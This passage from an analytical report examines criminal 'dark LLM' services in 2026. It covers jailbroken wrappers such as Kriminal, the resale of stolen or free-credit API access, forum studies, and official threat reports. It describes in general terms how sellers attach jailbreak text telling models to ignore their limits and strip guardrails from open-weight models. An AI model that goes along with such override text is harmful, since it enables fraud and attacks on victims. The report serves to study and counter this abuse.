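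BI.ZONE's tests agree better with the other evidence. BI.ZONE tried the most popular uncensored models and found that none produced a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts were well structured overall, but essential parts were broken or worked only partly, and the worst scripts did not run. BI.ZONE concluded that the models could save an experienced attacker time but could not make up for a beginner's lack of skill. That conclusion applies to the products it tested in the first half of 2026, and a wrapper around a stronger mainstream model might do better.

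### Where the access comes from

The simplest way to get model access for a wrapper is to open an account and pay. The billing links in Kriminal's code suggest that its operators buy credit from xAI and OpenRouter, as any software developer would.

Other resellers exploit free credits. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes services that charge as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official subscription price. One of them, Poison Claude, collected the $100 credits that Amazon's cloud business gives new customers and used them to pay for its own customers' requests to Claude. A configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Resellers could gain more from larger promotions, since Google gives AI startups up to $350,000 in credits and Anthropic gives them up to $100,000. Resellers use bots to open fake accounts in bulk. At one AI video company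 that offered free trials, Kirk's team at Okta, which sells login security, counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses in a month.

A third source is theft. Malware on a victim's computer can copy API keys and session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a website. A thief who loads a stolen token into another browser may get into the account without a password. On 2 August 2026, a criminal released data from 5,871 infected computers for free on Telegram. Okta examined the data and found 561 different tokens for Anthropic accounts, 164 of which had not yet expired, and 24 working API keys for various AI services.

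However, Okta's statement that most of the infected computers held AI-related tokens is misleading. It depends on counting Google logins, which appeared on 4,144 machines. Google uses the same login for all its services, so a stolen token may belong to someone who has only used its email. Anthropic's tokens, which are a clearer sign of AI use, appeared on 404 machines, or about 7 percent.

These logins are regularly bought and sold. Trellix found a buyer on the Exploit forum who paid according to the victim's subscription and how much of its allowance remained. The buyer paid 50 cents for a login to Claude's basic paid plan with almost no allowance left, and $35 for one to the most expensive plan with at least half left.

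The victims' losses can be far larger. Okta cites recent cases where a software architect received an unexpected bill for $25,000, an AI testing organisation lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen key, and a third victim faced a bill of nearly $1 million. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) likewise puts victims' fraudulent cloud charges at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

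Most of this access seems to be cheap but not jailbroken. Neither Kirk nor Okta describes a reseller adding a jailbreak, and Poison Claude simply passed questions to Claude and returned the answers. The operators of CheapAI, a similar service, promise to add no filters of their own. That promise leaves the model's original guardrails in place, although Trellix cites it in calling the service genuinely unfiltered. Many customers may only want to save money or get around a regional block. Kirk thinks it highly probable that some are in China, where people cannot directly use the leading American models. The size of a victim's bill therefore reflects how much someone used the stolen access and can't establish whether they used it for cybercrime.

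A seller can turn stolen access to a model into a dark LLM by adding a jailbreak and reselling the two together. Microsoft has sued one group of such sellers.

### Shutting the services down

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in December 2024 and published an account of the group in February 2025. According to Microsoft, members used customers' exposed login details to get into its AI services, altered what the services would produce, and resold access with instructions for making prohibited content. That content included sexual images of celebrities, so this was not mainly a hacking service. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and the company then named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A lawsuit can expose the people behind a service, which an account ban cannot, but an American court has limited power over a defendant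 in Iran.

Revoking a stolen key is faster and ends access immediately, once someone notices the theft. Okta reports that some AI providers now detect abuse of stolen accounts, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards. Customers can cap spending on a key or restrict it to known IP addresses. A newer defence ties a session token to one device, so a stolen copy does not work on another. Chrome for Windows has supported this since a March 2026 release, but each website must also add support.

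Kriminal pays its suppliers rather than using stolen keys that could be revoked, so the suppliers have to decide to drop it. ThreatDown thinks this makes the service resilient. The company that carries Kriminal's web traffic cannot tell what the traffic is for, and the payment processor cannot tell what a customer bought. Closing the whole operation would take about a dozen separate complaints, each to a company that sees only its own part.

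This underestimates what xAI can see. If Kriminal attaches the same block of text to every request, xAI receives a message that names the product and tells the model to ignore its limits. xAI could search for that text and close the account, which would cut off the main model behind every chat. The operators could recover with new wording, a new account or another model, but each ban would delay them and perhaps drive away customers.

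None of these measures works against a model that runs on the seller's own machine. Once a seller has downloaded the files of an open-weight model, there is no account to ban, no key to revoke and no provider that receives the customers' questions. A web host or payment company can still drop the shop, and a court can order the seizure of its website, but the seller can connect the same files to a new website.

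Selling the software itself removes even that weak point. Trellix found an advertisement for APEX AI, a tool that customers run themselves, so their copies would keep running if the seller disappeared. The advertisement claims that the tool can plan an attack from only the target's web domain, but Trellix could not verify that it works as advertised.

A criminal who uses an open-weight model usually has to accept weaker performance. In their study, Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. If that is right, a provider that keeps criminals off its newest model delays their access to similar abilities by about that long.

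## What criminal forums and official reports show about use

Criminals can buy dark LLMs such as Kriminal and Luciferus. It is harder to find out how many criminals rely on them, because sellers' claims are advertising and satisfied customers have little reason to talk. Researchers have looked for evidence in conversations between criminals and in the traces of attacks.

### Reading the forums

The most thorough study of those conversations is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, first released in March 2026. They used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages spanning over 15 years. Anyone can join the forums in their sample.

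The researchers searched the archive for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept a whole thread if any post in it matched. They then discarded threads started before November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. That left 97,895 threads, up to 10 December 2025. Broad terms such as "model" also match irrelevant discussions, so this total does not measure interest in AI.

They read 3,203 of the threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics that software had identified. An open-weight model selected the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding or hacking. About a fifth of its choices were irrelevant, and Hughes and colleagues warn that this sample alone would have been misleading because it missed more common uses of AI. One of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions. A revised version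 of the study extends the period to 10 July 2026 and adds a reading of 575 threads.

This method is not ideal for studying dark LLMs. The model that chose most of the closely read threads was used to find threads about coding, so it could easily have missed one in which someone used WormGPT to write phishing emails. The random samples and extra reading only partly make up for this.

### What forum users did with "Dark AI"

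Hughes and colleagues call dark LLMs "Dark AI". Until late 2024, developers promoted new ones on most of the major forums. Many users asked for free access. Others speculated about the future of hacking or posted chats to show that the chatbot would discuss crime, usually in very general terms.

Users rarely described using a dark LLM in practice. Many reviewers did not find the products particularly useful and complained that the code needed an expert to fix it. The researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had learned a criminal skill from a dark LLM or that a beginner had built a working tool with one.

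Discussion of these products has declined since early 2024. WormGPT, the most famous, never appeared in more than 25 threads at a time. Sellers were still launching services in 2026, so less discussion does not mean that supply fell.

Many users switched to jailbreaking mainstream models themselves. This worked at first, but from late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the downloaded copy, but these models were slower and gave worse results. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails help even though determined people get around them, because the extra effort makes it harder to run a criminal business at scale.

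Because jailbreaks soon stop working, jailbreak-as-a-service sellers who promise to keep theirs working should attract customers. Forum users showed little interest, probably because most of them didn't need a jailbreak. They mainly wanted help with ordinary programming, often for a legitimate job or a hobby, and mainstream chatbots will readily do tasks such as writing a script to sort email. From January 2026, forum users adopted Claude in large numbers, again mostly for generic coding. They also repeatedly hit usage limits, which supported an active trade in cheap accounts and, by 2026, a growing number of scams offering fake access to Claude.

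Sexual images were an exception. In 2023 one seller offered AI-generated nude pictures of any woman for $1 each. Mainstream models generally refused such requests, so customers had a reason to pay someone who could get around the guardrails.

### Why beginners can do without a chatbot

Hughes and colleagues argue that a lack of technical knowledge is much less of a barrier to cybercrime than warnings about dark LLMs often assume. Forum members already sell or give away scripts, website templates and guides, and beginners can rent many criminal tools as a service. A finished script is more useful to a beginner than a chatbot that might write a new one, particularly since forum users report that you need to know some programming to ask for the right thing and notice mistakes. Much of the difficulty in running a criminal business is in administration, avoiding bans and turning the proceeds into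 usable money.

Newcomers also go to forums for company. They want the respect of the people they learn from, which technical skill earns. When one user explained how to disguise malware with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, another joked that a security analyst facing such opponents could get by working an hour a day. Hughes and colleagues compare experimenting with dark LLMs to installing Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Both let people feel like hackers and bond with other enthusiasts, but have little to do with actual crime.

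This argument is convincing for people who post on forums, but they are not a random sample of beginners. Someone who would rather learn from a chatbot than from strangers may never join a forum, and so would not appear in CrimeBB.

### Counting posts and advertisements

Security companies' counts seem to show a fast-growing market. In June 2026, Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, presented an analysis of 4,000 entries, 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five specialised markets. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February.

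The market is unlikely to have grown 39-fold in two months. Criminals had already been discussing AI for three years, yet the December figure equals fewer than one post per two sources. Halcyon may have counted only a narrow kind of post, or collected much less material in December.

The count also covers much more than dark LLMs. Halcyon included deepfake tools for identity fraud and an AI call centre that plays background office noise to reassure victims. Most of the offerings were jailbroken or stolen AI services, starting at 10 cents for a stolen ChatGPT account. Stolen accounts are not dark LLMs, but Halcyon grouped them with jailbroken services, so we can't tell from its count how many of these sellers offered a jailbreak. Kaiser also described WormGPT as an AI system built from scratch, although its seller said it ran on GPT-J.

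Bitsight, another security company, tracked thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and separated dark LLMs from other AI topics (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*). Discussion of AI grew by 45 percent, while mentions of branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT fell by 8.7 percent, so these brands' share of AI discussion fell by more than a third. Jailbreaking was the largest topic and grew by about three quarters. Mentions of open-weight models also rose sharply, and some users were removing the models' guardrails themselves.

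These figures support Hughes and colleagues' finding that interest has moved away from branded products, although they measure discussion rather than use. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49 percent over the same months, and Bitsight thinks police action and moves to private channels probably explain part of the drop. Discussion of criminal chatbots could have moved to private channels too.

There is better evidence that many people have at least tried a dark LLM. Pogorelec reports that a breach of WormGPT earlier in 2026 exposed the details of roughly 19,000 users. Several sellers have used that name, and many of the users may never have paid. At the Russian service whose code leaked, only about one in 20 registered users had paid.

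The security company Flashpoint reported a far larger count of more than 22 million posts about criminal AI toolkits in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). That equals more than a fifth of the entire CrimeBB archive, which covers every kind of cybercrime over 15 years. Flashpoint drew on encrypted channels and attackers' own infrastructure as well as forums. Sellers can also post the same advertisement many times, so the number of posts doesn't measure how many products exist or how many people use them.

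### AI in actual attacks

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered such attacks but gives no total.

The attackers used agentic frameworks, software that lets a model carry out a series of steps with little human direction. Developers originally made these frameworks for authorised security tests. The NCSC was most worried about Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of such frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

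The NCSC's account is strong evidence that criminals are using AI in attacks, but it does little to show that they are using products like Kriminal, because an open model or a resold API connection is not necessarily a dark LLM.

Bitsight found MONST3R-AI, a tool sold to criminals that searches other people's systems for weaknesses. Its seller hosts no model, so the buyer supplies stolen API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sets a spending limit and enters a list of targets. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

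The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. The frameworks they used gave them no new abilities, but worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. This fits Hughes and colleagues' view that AI mostly automates what criminals could already do. Automation can still cause a great deal of harm, because it makes it much easier to find a forgotten password or unprotected server that might have gone unnoticed for years.

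### ENISA's claims

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. According to a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*, criminal groups used commercial models as well as the dark LLMs WormGPT, EscapeGPT and FraudGPT. They supposedly used them to automate social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access or information, and to develop malicious tools faster.

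ENISA probably did not learn this from its own investigations. It worked mainly from open sources, supplemented by anonymised information from member states and partners, and its overview classifies incidents by attack method and motive rather than by AI model. The names also suggest that ENISA was repeating earlier coverage, because the original WormGPT had closed in August 2023 and two research teams that tried to buy FraudGPT never got a working product. Some groups may have used later products with the same names in attacks, but the passage identifies no such attack.

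ENISA's best-known statistic has a similar problem. In one passage, ENISA writes that AI had reportedly played some part in more than 80 percent of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025. The word "reportedly" shows that ENISA took the figure from someone else. The summary applies the same figure to all "observed social engineering activity worldwide", which also includes phone calls and text messages. Neither version separates the use of dark LLMs from the use of ordinary ChatGPT.

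The report's sourcing has also drawn criticism. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, researchers at a German university found many false sources in two ENISA publications, with strong signs that an AI had invented them. In one, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. The passage on dark LLMs may still be accurate, but it can't be relied on as independent confirmation of what security companies had already reported.

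### How far the accounts conflict

| Source | Period | What it examined | Does it concern dark LLMs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to July 2026 | Threads on open forums | Yes, separately from other AI use |
| Halcyon, in Muncaster | December 2025 to February 2026 | Posts mentioning AI crime tools | Partly, mixed with other products |
| Bitsight, in Pogorelec | February to August 2026 | Posts on 16 forums | Yes, separately from other AI topics |
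| NCSC, in Martin | September to November 2026 | AI-assisted attacks | No, it describes open models and resold access |
| ENISA, in Boutemeur and colleagues | July 2024 to June 2025 | Incidents, mainly from open sources | Names three but does not count their use |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from treating dark LLMs and criminal use of AI as the same thing. Hughes et al. and Bitsight separated the two, and both found that criminals' interest in other AI tools had grown while interest in branded criminal chatbots had fallen. ReliaQuest, a security company, also found that forum users were focusing on mainstream and open-weight models. In 2024, TrendAI had reported that criminals preferred jailbreaking existing models to building their own.

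The sources' dates explain some of the remaining disagreement. Hughes and colleagues summarised their advice to governments and industry as "don't panic", but their data end two months before the rise that the NCSC describes. In June, Rapid7 also wrote that attackers were not adopting fully autonomous hacking as expected. Both assessments could have been right at the time but out of date by the autumn.

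The accounts disagree about how well guardrails work. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analyses files that attackers left behind and finds that most of the attackers got models to comply without sophisticated techniques. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found forum users struggling to keep jailbreaks working. The difference may arise because people who can't get past a guardrail ask for help on forums, while those who succeed are more likely to leave behind the kind of files that Cisco Talos studied. If so, guardrails are less effective than the forum posts suggest but more effective than the files suggest.

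Both studies indicate that existing skill matters. Cisco Talos saw beginners produce malicious tools with limited abilities and success, while advanced users achieved far more. Forums may reveal little about those advanced users. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes forum debates about which model to use as typical of the less skilled end of the market.

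### Use that neither forums nor victims can reveal

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see invitation-only groups or private communication. They argue that a method that worked would normally produce a trade in guides, add-ons and support, as earlier criminal tools did. They saw far more of this sort of activity around AI-generated websites, social media bots and romance scams than around hacking. That makes it unlikely that large numbers of ordinary forum users were secretly succeeding with dark LLMs. A skilled group that earns more by keeping its methods to itself could more easily have gone unnoticed. Flashpoint reports that much of the criminal tooling has already disappeared from public view and that some criminals run their own unrestricted models privately.

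In July 2026, ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face labeled as lacking guardrails. Together they had been downloaded over 22 million times in 30 days. Most of those downloads may have nothing to do with crime, but when a criminal runs such a model locally, researchers have no provider records or seller's customer list to examine.

Investigators may recover a phishing email, malware and network records from a victim, but these do not normally identify the model the attacker used. Even if investigators could reliably recognise Grok's writing, they could not tell from the text whether the attacker had used Grok directly or through Kriminal, since the same model produces the text in both cases. xAI might be able to tell from its records if it could match the attack to a request. If the attacker used a local model, investigators depend on the attacker's own files surviving.
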